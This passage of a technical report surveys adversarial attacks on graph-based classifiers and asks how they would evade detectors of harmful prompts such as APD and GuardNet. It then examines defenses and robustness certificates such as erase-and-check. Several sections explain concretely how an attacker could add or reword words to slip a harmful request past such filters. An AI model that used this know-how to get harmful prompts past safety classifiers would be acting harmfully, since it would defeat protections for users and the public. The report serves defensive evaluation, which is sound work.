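The attacker with full access to the classifier did worse than the two who could only query it. Dai and colleagues suspect the pooling step is the cause, because it spreads the gradient almost evenly over all nodes and so hides which edges matter. GuardNet also pools its tokens, so a simple gradient attack doing poorly against it wouldn't be good evidence that it is robust.

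RL-S2V also worked without queries on the graphs it attacked. After training on one test set, it reduced accuracy on 150 new graphs from 97.3% to 40.0% (15–20 nodes, three rounds). An attacker could therefore train the attack on some inputs and reuse it on others, which makes a limit on queries per prompt less useful. Dai and colleagues don't state how many edges the attacker could change in these tests, so the results are hard to compare with later ones.

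The task also has an exact solution that the GNN failed to learn. A classifier that counts the Laplacian's zero eigenvalues would be right on every graph, so no valid edit could fool it. The attack exposed the GNN's poor approximation of this count. Nobody has found a graph property that determines whether a request is harmful, so a detector has to rely on an approximation learned from examples.

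Later work kept the approach but changed which edits the attacker could make. *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (2019), for example, attacks graph classifiers with a series of rewiring operations chosen by reinforcement learning.

### Following the gradient

An edge is either present or absent, so an attacker can't adjust it gradually. Xu and colleagues addressed this in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) by giving each pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping its edge. Each step of their attack adjusts these probabilities to raise the model's loss, then scales them back so that the expected number of flips stays within the budget. The attack then samples several graphs from the final probabilities and keeps the most effective one. To compute the gradients, the attacker needs the model's weights or a surrogate model.

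The toy food detector from the start of the report shows why the last step matters. It flags "The old baker sells warm bread" because the mean score, 0.252, exceeds 0.24. The gradient estimates how far each edit would lower the score:

| Edit | Estimated drop | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|
| Add an edge of weight 1 between "sells" and "warm" | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| Delete warm–bread | 0.034 | 0.077 |
| Delete baker–bread | 0.016 | 0.019 |

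All three edits get the sentence past the detector, but ranking them by gradient puts the first two in the wrong order. This happens because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an edge's weight, while the attacker has to add or remove a whole edge. Sampling several graphs and running the real classifier on each corrects many such mistakes.

Storing a probability for every pair of nodes is impractical in large graphs. A citation network of 169,343 papers, a common test case, has about 14 billion pairs. Geisler and colleagues' *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) addresses this with an attack called PRBCD, which works on one random block of pairs at a time. This is unnecessary for editing the edges of a 20-word prompt, but it becomes useful when the attacker can also choose new nodes, because every word in the vocabulary is then a candidate.

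### Graph transformers and injected nodes

Foth and colleagues applied PRBCD to graph transformers, in which every node can use information from every other node and the edges mostly enter as extra features, such as path lengths, random-walk probabilities or eigenvectors of the Laplacian. Many of these features change abruptly when an edge is added or removed, so the researchers used smooth versions to compute gradients and then tested the resulting graphs on the real model. They assumed that the attacker knows everything about the model.

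One of their tests used discussion threads from Reddit, which are close to prompts in size, with 24 nodes on average and one label per graph. The nodes have no features, so the classifiers could use only the graph's structure. For most models, accuracy fell nearly to zero when the attacker could change up to 80% of the edges, but that budget is too large for the result to mean much by itself. The more telling result is that random search never worked well with the same number of model evaluations. A detector that withstands random rewording may therefore still be easy to fool with a gradient-based attack.

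Their other test used node injection, which adds nodes without changing the existing graph. Each graph shows how a news story spread on social media, with the story at the root and the users who shared it as the other nodes. The classifier predicts whether the story is fake. The attacker could attach users from other graphs in the dataset but couldn't invent their features, and the result had to remain a valid tree of shares. A budget of 10% of the edges allowed about six extra users for an average celebrity story and 13 for a political one. The table gives accuracy on 50 test graphs, averaged over four runs.

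| Model | Structural features | Political news: clean, random, attack | Celebrity news: clean, random, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | Degrees, path lengths | 92.0%, 85.0%, 66.5% | 98.0%, 61.5%, 38.0% |
| GRIT | Random walks | 98.0%, 76.0%, 34.5% | 84.0%, 82.0%, 73.5% |
| SAN | Laplacian eigenvalues and eigenvectors | 86.0%, 86.0%, 77.0% | 98.0%, 87.5%, 89.5% |

Changing 2% of the edges halved the accuracy of some models. An ordinary graph convolutional network was considerably more robust than some of the transformers.

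SAN is the closest of these models to a spectral intent classifier, and it looks the most robust, but that may be mostly because the attack was weak. On celebrity news, random changes hurt SAN slightly more than the gradient attack did, and on the Reddit threads, edits copied from an attack on a plain GNN also worked better than the gradient attack. The arbitrary signs and unstable directions of eigenvectors make useful gradients hard to compute. Foth and colleagues used an approximation that avoids the worst of these problems, but they acknowledge that it may add noise to the search. SAN's results are therefore weak evidence that Laplacian features make a detector hard to evade.

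Node injection is the standard attack most like adding words to a prompt, although the prompt's writer can't directly choose the new words' edges.

### Moving the spectrum as far as possible

Lin, Blaser and Wang take a different approach in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* (2022). Instead of targeting a classifier's output, the attacker looks for edits that move the eigenvalues as far as possible from where they started. A simple measure is

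distance = √(Σ (new λ_k − old λ_k)²),

with both lists of eigenvalues sorted from smallest to largest. Anyone who can compute the graph can compute this distance, without the classifier or its training data. To get usable gradients, Lin and colleagues add a little random noise to the Laplacian so that no two eigenvalues are exactly equal.

Moving the spectrum a long way isn't the same as evading a detector, however. The eight-word graph with two groups of four and a single bridge is a good illustration (using the unnormalized Laplacian):

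| Edit | Spectral distance | λ2 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an edge inside a group, away from the bridge | 2.00 | 0.354 → 0.354 |
| Remove the bridge | 1.68 | 0.354 → 0 |
| Add a second bridge | 1.35 | 0.354 → 0.764 |

The first edit moves the spectrum as far as any single edge of weight 1 can, but it does not change λ2. If the detector relies on λ2, an attacker who maximizes the distance wastes the budget. The distance also does not measure the direction of the change, so the edit might make a harmful prompt look more suspicious. To evade a spectral intent classifier, the attacker would have to move the spectrum toward that of harmless prompts.

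Defenders can still use spectral distance to test a detector. If small rewordings of harmless sentences produce large spectral distances, the features are unstable and the detector probably needs a better graph.

### What doesn't carry over from large networks

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, which is probably the best-known greedy attack. It targets one node in a large network, such as a paper whose topic the classifier has to predict. Nettack changes one edge or node feature at a time, choosing the edit that most increases the score of the highest-scoring wrong class relative to the correct one. To do this quickly, it uses a simplified surrogate of the target GNN, where calculating the effect of an edit takes only a few arithmetic operations. The attacker knows the data but not the final model, which in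 the main setting is trained on the changed graph.

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on two citation networks and a network of political blogs, with 1,222 to 2,810 nodes. They report that a few edits sharply reduced accuracy on the targets and also worked against other models. Dai and colleagues measured the effect of deleting a single edge in such networks. On Cora, a citation network, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 71.2% with RL-S2V, a learned search, and to 70.7% with an exhaustive search, so learned search can come close to the best possible edit.

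The drop of ten percentage points shouldn't be carried over to prompts. A paper in Cora has about four links on average, so one deletion can remove a quarter of the evidence a classifier gets from its neighbors, while the same deletion hardly changes anything in a dense prompt graph. Expressing the budget as a percentage of edges is just as misleading, because 5% is about 400 edges in the larger of Nettack's citation networks but a single arc in the dependency graph of a 20-word sentence.

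Some findings don't apply to prompts. Nettack can change a node's label by editing only the node's neighbors, but a prompt's writer doesn't need this ability. Nettack also keeps the distribution of node degrees close to the original to hide the attack, but the graph of a 20-word prompt has too few nodes to test that distribution meaningfully.

Many defenses also rely on the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class, as when papers cite others on the same topic. The words in a prompt have no classes of their own, so these defenses have no such pattern to restore.

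### Defenses and the attackers who know them

Published defenses against structural attacks mostly clean the graph, change how nodes combine information from their neighbors, or change the training. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, reviewed 49 of them and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attacker. They chose seven, before running any experiments, and designed a new attack for each. Four of the seven show how this works:

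| Defense | Idea | What the adaptive attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Delete edges between nodes with dissimilar features | Adds only edges that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Keep only the main patterns of the adjacency matrix (a low-rank approximation) | Adds edges that fit those patterns, often to nodes with many neighbors |
| GNNGuard | Give dissimilar neighbors less weight | Deletes more edges instead of adding them |
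| Soft-Median-GDC | Replace the average over neighbors with a soft version of the median | Turns off edge filtering while computing gradients, and deletes more edges |

Across the seven defenses, robustness, a score that combines accuracy over a range of attack budgets, was on average 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under fixed ones. Almost half of the defenses did worse than an undefended graph convolutional network, and most of the others did about as well as it did. SVD-GCN's accuracy fell below 24% on a citation network after the attacker changed 2% of the edges. GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the data, and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their inventors had reported.

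Breaking these defenses wasn't always much work. A first successful attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

These experiments concerned node classification, so the 40% doesn't predict how much APD or GuardNet would lose. But the reason for the failures applies to any detector. A fixed attack tests only the edits someone chose, and a defense can learn to stop just those edits. Mujkanovic and colleagues also published their attacked graphs as a minimum test. A defense that fails on them isn't robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness, since SVD-GCN would partly pass without the graphs made specifically for it.

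Practice has improved somewhat since then. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026), for instance, proposes a method for cleaning graphs and includes in its threat model a white-box attacker who knows all the details of the defense. (The "prompts" in the title are learned additions to a graph, not text from users.)

Each kind of defense may also work poorly on a prompt graph. Edge pruning removes links between dissimilar nodes, which attackers in a social network can create at will. In APD's similarity graph, two dissimilar words already have a low edge weight, so removing the edge between them would have little effect. Pruning can also remove legitimate edges. In a citation network with 20% of its edges perturbed, the cleaning method in *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (2022) removed 77% of the adversarial edges but also 30% of the original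 ones. Jaccard-based pruning removed far more edges.

Aggregating neighbors with a median would protect a GNN detector from a single odd word, because one extreme neighbor hardly shifts the median. It wouldn't protect λ2, which depends on the whole matrix. If the detector also used a median to pool all the tokens, it could miss a short harmful request inside a long harmless story, because the harmful tokens would be the outliers.

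### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training trains the model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Mujkanovic and colleagues left it out of their comparison, and results in other studies vary. Dai and colleagues tried a version that takes little compute, deleting random edges during training, but it reduced the success rate of their attacks by only about one percentage point.

Foth and colleagues got better results by using real attacks during training. Graphormer, one of their most fragile models, became much more robust to injected nodes on both news datasets and clearly surpassed a graph convolutional network trained in the same way, which gained little. They attribute the difference to attention, since a model that can learn which nodes to ignore can adapt more. If they're right, GuardNet, which weights neighbors by learned attention, could also benefit. But this training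 takes at least twice as many model evaluations as normal training, multiplied by the number of graphs in a batch, and it has to recompute the structural features after every edit.

*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training on mild attacks also helped against much stronger ones. The attacks hid malicious network traffic by adding harmless connections to random targets or by adding nodes. Adding nodes affected the original detector only when more than 100 were added. But random targets make a weak attack, and the classifier might do worse against an attacker who chose the connections carefully.

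Rewording a request changes the node features along with the edges, so defenses against feature attacks matter too. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) tests one such defense, GCORN, on graph classification. On a set of protein graphs, a gradient attack reduced the accuracy of a plain graph convolutional network from 73.4% to 56.7%, and that of GCORN from 74.1% to 65.4%. On a set of chemical compounds, the plain network fell from 75.7% to 54.9% and GCORN from 74.8% to 62.4%. GCORN's loss was about 40% to 50% smaller, and its accuracy without an attack was within one percentage point of the plain network's.

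Adversarial training for a prompt detector should use reworded prompts instead of edited graphs. A detector trained on edited graphs learns to resist many graphs that no prompt produces, and it may miss those that an attacker's prompts can produce.

### Graphs whose nodes carry text

Since about 2024, researchers have turned to graphs whose nodes each have a text, such as papers with abstracts or products with descriptions. Attackers can change the edges, the texts or both. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared many models on ten such datasets. In the main evasion tests, the structural attack changed 20% of the edges, and the textual attack used a language model to rewrite the text of 40% of the test nodes. Models tended to withstand one kind of attack but rarely both.

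*ZeroGAR* (2026) finds the same pattern in models that classify graphs they weren't trained on. The table gives the average relative drop in accuracy:

| Type of model | Structural attack | Textual attack | Node injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 18.4% | 8.3% | 19.2% |
| Language model that reads the graph as text | 3.1% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Language model that receives the graph as special tokens | 2.5% | 20.3% | 7.0% |

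A GNN relies on a node's neighbors, so incorrect links make it less accurate, but it can compensate for misleading text. Structural attacks and injected nodes affect a language model less because it relies on the node's own text, which they leave unchanged.

The pattern isn't fully consistent across studies. Lei and colleagues describe LLaGA, a language model that takes in graph embeddings, as relatively stable under textual attacks. In *TrustGLM* (2025), LLaGA was the model most vulnerable to textual attacks, which succeeded up to 46.8% of the time on Cora. The two studies used different attacks, and a model may well resist one and not the other.

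The damage from a structural attack depends on the dataset as well as the model. Lei and colleagues found that these attacks do the most damage on datasets where the links add a lot of accuracy, and little where the text alone is nearly sufficient. Detectors of harmful prompts may likewise be more vulnerable the more their accuracy depends on the graph.

GNNGuard did surprisingly well in their structural tests, ranking near the top once it measured similarity with a modern text encoder instead of word counts. But the attacker in the main comparison had optimized the edits against a different GNN that used word counts. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn about this kind of test. The high ranking therefore shows that better text features help against transferred attacks, but not necessarily against adaptive ones. GNNGuard was also among the models weak against textual attacks.

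Lei and colleagues propose a language model called SFT-auto to avoid the trade-off. It first checks whether a node's text or links look tampered with. If the text seems altered, the model ignores it and classifies the node from its neighbors. If the links seem altered, the model uses the node's own text and the neighbors that remain after filtering. In their tests, SFT-auto was more balanced than any other model.

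This solution requires two sources of evidence that an attacker has to corrupt separately. Citations and abstracts meet that condition reasonably well, but a graph built only from a prompt doesn't, because a single rewording changes both the text and the graph, leaving the detector with no unaltered evidence. Adding such a graph to a text classifier may still improve accuracy, but it doesn't provide an independent check. G-Guard's labeled reference questions come closer to providing one.

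### When the attacker has to write the new node

NIPA, an early node injection method, used reinforcement learning to connect the new nodes. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) reports that it worked best in sparse networks. Early work on node injection let the attacker choose the new node's features as numbers, but if the features are meant to represent a text, an arbitrary list of numbers may not correspond to any text.

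In text-level injection, the attacker must write text for each new node. Lei and colleagues tested one such method, WTGIA, which first uses gradients to choose the words each new node should contain. A language model then writes a text under those restrictions. At a budget of 20% of the edges, the attacker added 60 papers to Cora, each with 17 links. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) chooses the connections and text features together, without a surrogate model or access to the target's internals.

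Foth and colleagues avoid having to write new nodes by reusing real ones from other graphs, which also makes the attack harder to notice. One simple defense removes any node whose similarity to its neighbors is below the lowest value in the training data. It would have caught none of their injected users, because no node in the attacked graphs fell below that limit. A detector that looks for odd words in a prompt would have similar difficulty catching added sentences that are ordinary and harmless.

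Writing real text also makes an attack depend on the encoder that turns the text into features. Lei and colleagues ran TextFooler, a program that replaces individual words while trying to preserve the meaning, against a graph convolutional network. They optimized the replacements for an encoder called MiniLM and then tested them on classifiers with three different encoders:

| Classifier's encoder | Accuracy on Cora | Accuracy on PubMed |
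|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (same as the attack) | 57.3% | 63.3% |
| Word counts | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| RoBERTa | 87.4% | 86.4% |

The replacements worked much better when the encoders matched, as they did on four of the other five datasets. This result is more relevant to prompts than most node-classification results, because prompt detectors also use an encoder to turn words into features. Keeping the encoder secret could therefore stop some attacks prepared in advance. Secrecy would help less against someone who can query the detector, and GuardNet's encoder is already public.

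## What robustness certificates guarantee

A robustness certificate proves that no change within a stated budget alters a classifier's decision on a given input. This guarantee also covers attacks developed later, as long as they stay within the budget. Researchers have certified some graph classifiers against as many as 25 changed edges. That budget is small for prompts, because adding one word to a 20-word prompt can add 20 edges to its graph. Certificates whose budgets count changed words suit prompts better, but they cover only some kinds of rewording, and many require running the detector hundreds or thousands of times per prompt.

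### A proof about one prompt

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, define a certificate in terms of everything an attacker could do to one input. Let B(x) be the set of all inputs the attacker can reach from x within the budget. The classifier f is certifiably robust at x if

f(x̃) = f(x) for every x̃ in B(x).

For very small attack budgets, a defender can certify a verdict by running the detector on every graph the attacker could produce and confirming that the verdict never changes. An attacker who may change up to two edges of a 20-node graph can produce 18,145 different graphs, which GuardNet can check in about 12 minutes at 39 milliseconds each. With five edges, the check would take years, so larger budgets require a proof that covers many graphs at once.

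A detector could catch 92% of the harmful prompts in a test collection and still miss a one-word variant of each one it caught, so average accuracy does not measure robustness to attack. Researchers who work on certificates instead report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof covers at least a given attack budget. No attack within that budget can push accuracy on the test set below this figure.

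A certificate doesn't show that a decision is right. If a detector allows a harmful prompt, a certificate may only prove that the detector would still allow it under the perturbations the certificate covers. A certified detection rate, like any detection rate, means little without the false positive rate.

### The error bound in the APD paper

Fang and Fang say that they provide robustness guarantees for APD, but what they offer is a bound from learning theory. It limits how much worse a classifier can do on new prompts than on its training prompts:

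error on new prompts ≤ error on training prompts + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

Here m is the number of training prompts, |H| is the number of classifiers that training could have produced, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

Like the error bound of Kaul and colleagues, this isn't a certificate, because it assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. An attacker who finds one prompt that evades APD could submit it a thousand times and succeed every time without violating the bound.

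It is also vacuous for ordinary prompts. Fang and Fang don't give a value for |H|, but APD's classifier has four transformer layers of width 256, which have about 3.16 million parameters in the standard design. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, ln|H| is about 70 million. With 14,700 training prompts, the square root is about 49. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 49 doesn't exclude any possible error rate. Reducing the square root to 0.1 would take about 3.5 billion training prompts.

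The paper also states a simpler bound that leaves out the training error. This bound holds only for a classifier that makes no mistakes on its training data, so it does not apply to APD, which missed 6% to 8% of the adversarial prompts in its training sets.

An ordinary held-out test gives far more information about average accuracy. Fang and Fang kept about 3,150 prompts for testing. If those were independent draws, the true error rate is within 2.4 percentage points of the measured rate with 95% confidence, though near-duplicates in the data would weaken this. But the test result doesn't bound the error rate under attack either.

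### A certificate for λ2

A certificate is easy to derive for a simple spectral detector. Suppose the detector flags a prompt when λ2 is above 5, and a 20-word prompt has an edge of weight 0.6 between every pair of words, which gives λ2 = 12. By Weyl's inequality, deleting an edge of weight w lowers λ2 by at most 2w, which is 1.2 here. After any five deletions, λ2 is still at least 12 − 6 = 6, so the detector still flags the prompt. Adding edges or raising their weights cannot lower λ2, so neither helps the attacker.

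For six deletions the same calculation gives 4.8, so the certificate fails, but an attacker needs 11 deletions to succeed. In this graph λ2 falls fastest if every deleted edge belongs to the same word, and r such deletions lower it by 0.6(r + 1), so ten deletions still leave it at 5.4. Certificates are often cautious in this way, so a failed certificate doesn't show whether an attack exists.

This certificate only compares graphs of the same 20 words, so it does not cover an attacker who adds a 21st. As in the earlier example, adding a word connected to each of the others with a weight of 0.05 lowers λ2 to 1.05, and the detector allows the prompt. Any added word with a similarity below about 0.24 to all the others would also get the prompt through.

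A high enough minimum similarity between words would extend the proof to added words, but only because the detector would then flag every long prompt, harmful or not. If every similarity in a prompt of n words is at least s, then λ2 is at least ns. So if the encoder never gave two words a similarity below 0.25, every prompt of 21 or more words would have a λ2 of at least 5.25. Adding words to such a prompt could not bring λ2 down to 5, the level above which the detector flags a prompt.

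### Bounding the worst possible graph

A GNN has no formula as simple as Weyl's inequality, but researchers can still bound its worst case. *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks*, by Jin, Shi and colleagues, uses the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The attacker wants the permitted graph with the smallest margin. If that margin is above zero, no permitted graph changes the answer.

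Finding the smallest margin exactly is hard in an undirected graph, because changing the edge from node i to node j also changes the edge from j to i. Jin and colleagues first relax the problem by letting the two directions differ, with a penalty for every mismatch. Each node's edges then become a separate small problem, and dynamic programming finds the best way to divide the budget among the nodes. The undirected graphs are all still candidates and incur no penalty, so the relaxed minimum can't be higher than the true one, and it is a certificate if it is positive.

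Their second method replaces the set of graphs with the smallest convex set that contains it, and the margin with a convex function that lies below it. A search for the minimum of a convex function can't get stuck at a point that is lowest only among its neighbors. This method is slower, but it works better with ReLU, a common neural network step that sets negative values to zero.

They tested both methods on Enzymes, a set of protein graphs with a median of 32 nodes and 120 edges, for budgets of up to 20 edges. They also built an attack, so each graph was either certified, successfully attacked, or undecided. Almost no graphs were undecided with a linear GNN, and fewer than 20% were with ReLU, so the bounds are fairly tight. Training the GNN to keep its worst-case margin large considerably increased the number of certified graphs. However, the GNN labeled well under half of the test graphs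 correctly (there were six classes), so many of the certified answers must have been wrong.

The budget is also a poor match for prompts. Besides the overall limit, each node has its own limit, which depends on its number of edges. Under the looser of the two settings in the main tests, about 40% of the nodes couldn't change at all. The method also keeps the set of nodes fixed, so it doesn't allow adding a new word with 20 edges. The main proof doesn't cover learned attention between neighbors, and it covers only one round of message passing, though an appendix extends it to more rounds. Applying the proof to GuardNet would take new mathematics. Running time is less of a problem, at about one second per class on Enzymes and 28 seconds on graphs with a median of 284 nodes.

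### Voting over random graphs

Randomized smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of a graph, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer, so it requires no analysis of the classifier's inner workings. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) flips each pair of nodes with a fixed probability, 30% by default. Flipping a pair deletes its edge if there is one and adds an edge if there isn't.

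The certificate rests on the overlap between the original graph and the attacked one. Suppose the attacker deletes a single edge. That edge is present in 70% of the copies of the original graph and in 30% of the copies of the attacked graph, and everything else about the copies is equally likely in both cases. The two graphs therefore produce the same copies with somewhat different frequencies, which limits how far the vote can shift. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, gives the exact worst case. If 95% of the copies of a harmful prompt's graph get the label "harmful", the worst cases are:

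| Pairs changed by the attacker | Lowest possible vote for "harmful" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% |
| 1 | 88.3% |
| 2 | 72.8% |
| 3 | 60.3% |
| 4 | 53.2% |
| 5 | 42.7% |

The certificate covers four changes, regardless of the graph's size or which classifier does the voting. Wang and colleagues prove that no better guarantee is possible without knowing more about the classifier.

The difficulty is getting 95% of the votes. The dependency graph of a 20-word sentence has 19 arcs and 171 word pairs with no arc. Flipping 30% of all pairs removes about six of the real arcs and adds about 51 false ones, so the graph retains little of the sentence's grammar.

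Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use separate probabilities for deleting and adding edges, and certify a separate budget for each. With a 30% chance of deleting each arc and a 1% chance of adding one at each empty pair, the sentence loses about six arcs and gains only two. The graph stays recognizable, but a 95% vote now covers one deleted arc and no added arcs, so the guarantee doesn't cover adding a word, which always adds an arc. Raising the deletion probability to 60% would cover one added arc, but would leave the classifier with only about eight of the 19 real arcs.

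Wang and colleagues report certified accuracies of 45%, 45% and 40% for budgets of 5, 10 and 15 edges on MUTAG, a set of 188 chemical compounds with about 18 atoms each. The graphs are close to short prompts in size, but the accuracies aren't encouraging, because there are only two classes and a program that always gave the more common answer would be right about half the time or more under any attack. The test set had only about 19 compounds, so the drop from 45% to 40% is a single compound.

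These figures required 50,000 random copies per graph. At 39 milliseconds per copy, a detector would need more than half an hour to process one prompt. The guarantee is still statistical, because the vote share is estimated from a sample. Wang and colleagues use a confidence level of 99.9%.

### Voting over pieces of the graph

*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the random copies with a fixed division of the graph. It gives every node an ID and feeds the IDs of an edge's two ends into a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a random-looking number. That number determines which of about 30 subgraphs the edge belongs to. The classifier labels each subgraph, and a majority vote sets the final label. Because each edge is in only one subgraph, an attacker who changes one edge can change at most one vote.

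Suppose 31 subgraphs vote 24 to 7 for "harmful". Eight changed edges can at worst make the vote 16 to 15, which is still "harmful", but nine could make it 15 to 16. The certificate therefore covers eight changes, which is half the lead, rounded down. (The formula printed in *GNNCert* can give nine here, depending on the tie-breaking rule, but the one in a later paper by Li and Wang gives eight.) This guarantee is certain and involves no sampling. The method is also faster than smoothing. Classifying the MUTAG test set took 8 seconds, compared with 25 to 48 seconds for three earlier methods that used 1,000 copies per graph.

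Voting can also help in practice. In a side experiment, Xia and colleagues let a white-box attack change up to five edges per graph. The accuracy of a standard GNN fell from 76% to 2%, while *GNNCert* kept an accuracy of 68% under the same changes.

A certificate for eight edge changes may cover eight added adverbs in a dependency graph, but it doesn't cover even one added word in a 20-word graph with an edge between every pair. The added word creates 20 new edges. Some would fall in the same subgraph, but on average about 15 of the 31 subgraphs would change, far more than eight.

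Using a word's position in the prompt as its node ID is also risky, because adding a word at the start shifts every other ID by one, and the hash function may then send every edge to a different subgraph. Using the word itself as the ID avoids this, except when a word occurs twice. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) mentions a similar problem with methods that compare two programs, where rewriting the code can change many node numbers and edges without changing what the program does.

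*AGNNCert* solves the problem of the 20 new edges. In its node-centric version, the hash function sorts nodes, rather than edges, into groups, and each subgraph keeps only the nodes of its own group. A new node then affects at most one vote, however many edges it has. With a vote of 24 to 7, the certificate would cover eight added words. In tests on four collections of molecules and proteins, Li and Wang certified correct answers for about 60% of the graphs when the attacker could make ten changes in total to nodes, edges and features. For some graphs, the certificate covered 25 changes.

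Applying this voting method to a short prompt creates a new problem because, in APD and GuardNet, adding one word also changes the embeddings of all the others, which could change every vote. To prevent this, the detector would have to encode each group of words separately.

The groups would also be tiny. If a hash function spreads 20 words over 31 groups, about 16 groups get no words. These empty groups all cast the same vote and form the majority, so the detector gives every 20-word prompt the label that the classifier gives an empty graph, whether "allow" or "block".

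With five groups of about four words each, a unanimous vote guarantees that adding two words can't change the result. That would be useful, but the classifier would have to recognize a harmful request from four scattered words. A toy detector for sentences about sharpening knives needs "sharpened" and "knife" in the same group, and the hash function will often separate them. Voting works when small pieces of the input still show what the whole is about, but harmful intent often depends on how the words combine, which is why the detector uses a graph.

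The method may be better suited to longer prompts, with whole sentences as nodes. Li and Wang tested something comparable on Big-Vul, a collection of C and C++ functions. Each node is a line of code, and the classifier decides whether the function has a security flaw. The average graph has 36 nodes and 117 edges. The features come from a layer that gives a piece of code the same numbers in any context, so changing one line doesn't change the features of the others. Accuracy was 69% with voting and 70% without it, but 60% of the functions were flawed, so always answering "flawed" would have scored about 60%. The certificate covered up to 24 edges. Testing took 65 seconds instead of 2.3, because every function needed 30 classifications.

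All of these proofs take the trained classifier as given, and Li and Wang warn that a poisoned classifier could weaken their bound. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* uses a similar vote to certify against changes to the training graphs, for budgets of up to 30.

### Certificates that count words

A certificate avoids the mismatch between edges and words if it treats the whole detector, including the encoder, parser and graph, as a black box that maps words to a verdict. The proof then doesn't depend on how any of these parts reacts to a new word. Bojchevski and colleagues note that their smoothing method also works for text and other sequences.

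A simple version keeps a random selection of the words and blanks out the rest. Suppose the detector makes many copies of a 20-word prompt, each with six of the words, then builds a new graph for every copy and classifies it. A given word appears in 30% of the copies, so replacing it can change at most 30% of the votes. If 95% of the votes were for "harmful", at least 65% still are, and the certificate covers any replacement of any one word. It doesn't cover two replacements, because 52% of the copies contain at least one of the two words, and changing that many votes could overturn the majority. With only three words per copy, the certificate would cover three replacements if the detector still recognized the request 95% of the time, but it probably wouldn't with so few words.

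Another version randomly replaces words with synonyms from a fixed list. The copies stay readable, so the detector is more likely to classify them correctly. But the guarantee covers only replacements on the list, and an attacker can use other words or rewrite the sentence.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) proposed a certificate for harmful prompts called erase-and-check. It runs a filter on the prompt as written and on every version produced by a permitted erasure of tokens, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version as harmful. If an attacker takes a request that the filter would catch and adds up to 20 tokens at the end to disguise it, one of the erasures removes exactly those tokens and restores the original request, which the filter catches. The proof needs no assumptions about the filter, so the filter could be APD or GuardNet. The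 certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on harmful prompts without any additions.

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, at 39 milliseconds per check, it comes to:

| Permitted additions | Versions to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | 0.8 seconds |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 | 71 seconds |
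| Up to three single tokens anywhere | 166,751 | 1.8 hours |

The method also raises the false positive rate, because a harmless prompt has to pass every check. If each check wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, as APD does, and the errors were independent, 21 checks would flag 55% of them. The versions are nearly identical, so the errors would mostly coincide and the real figure would be much lower. But it can't be below 3.7%, since the unaltered prompt is among the versions checked.

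Kumar and colleagues later added faster variants, which erase tokens at random or pick the erasures most likely to reveal a harmful request. These variants have no certificate because they skip most of the checks, so an operator who uses one has to rely on tests against known attacks.

The erase-and-check guarantee covers only text added to a request. If the attacker replaces a word of the request itself, no erasure restores the original wording, so the proof no longer applies. The filter may still catch the new wording.

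### What a guarantee for prompts has to cover

A useful certificate for a prompt detector would measure edits in words or sentences and cover the whole pipeline from text to verdict. It only has to guarantee that a blocked harmful prompt stays blocked after an edit, because an edit that gets a harmless prompt blocked annoys the user but doesn't help the attacker. Erase-and-check gives this one-sided guarantee, while the voting methods certify both "allow" and "block" verdicts.

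A guarantee can also be too strong if it covers too many edits. If a certificate covered every replacement of one word, the toy knife-sharpening detector would have to treat "sharpened" and "bought" alike, which would make it over-robust. The certificate should therefore cover only replacements that preserve the request. It can more safely cover a broad range of additions, because a request usually remains in the prompt when someone adds text around it.

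That suggests a design that might be fast enough to use. Many jailbreaks wrap a request in a story. A detector could check every run of consecutive sentences in a prompt. A 12-sentence prompt would need 78 checks, which would take about three seconds at GuardNet's speed. If the detector flags the request on its own, it will also flag it with any amount of story before and after it, as long as the request stays in its own sentences and its wording doesn't change. However, it would also block a teacher who quotes a harmful message and asks how to respond to it. An operator would have to measure how often that happens before relying on such a filter.

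None of these certificates covers free paraphrase. A proof needs an exact description of the permitted edits, and nobody has one for "every text that makes the same request". A larger edit budget doesn't solve this, because a thorough paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original, and a budget large enough to cover it would also include harmless prompts on other subjects.

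## Poisoning the training data and the reference graph

A certificate against evasion is little help if the detector learned from corrupted data. Some detectors also look up labeled questions or facts while they run, and a false entry takes effect without retraining.

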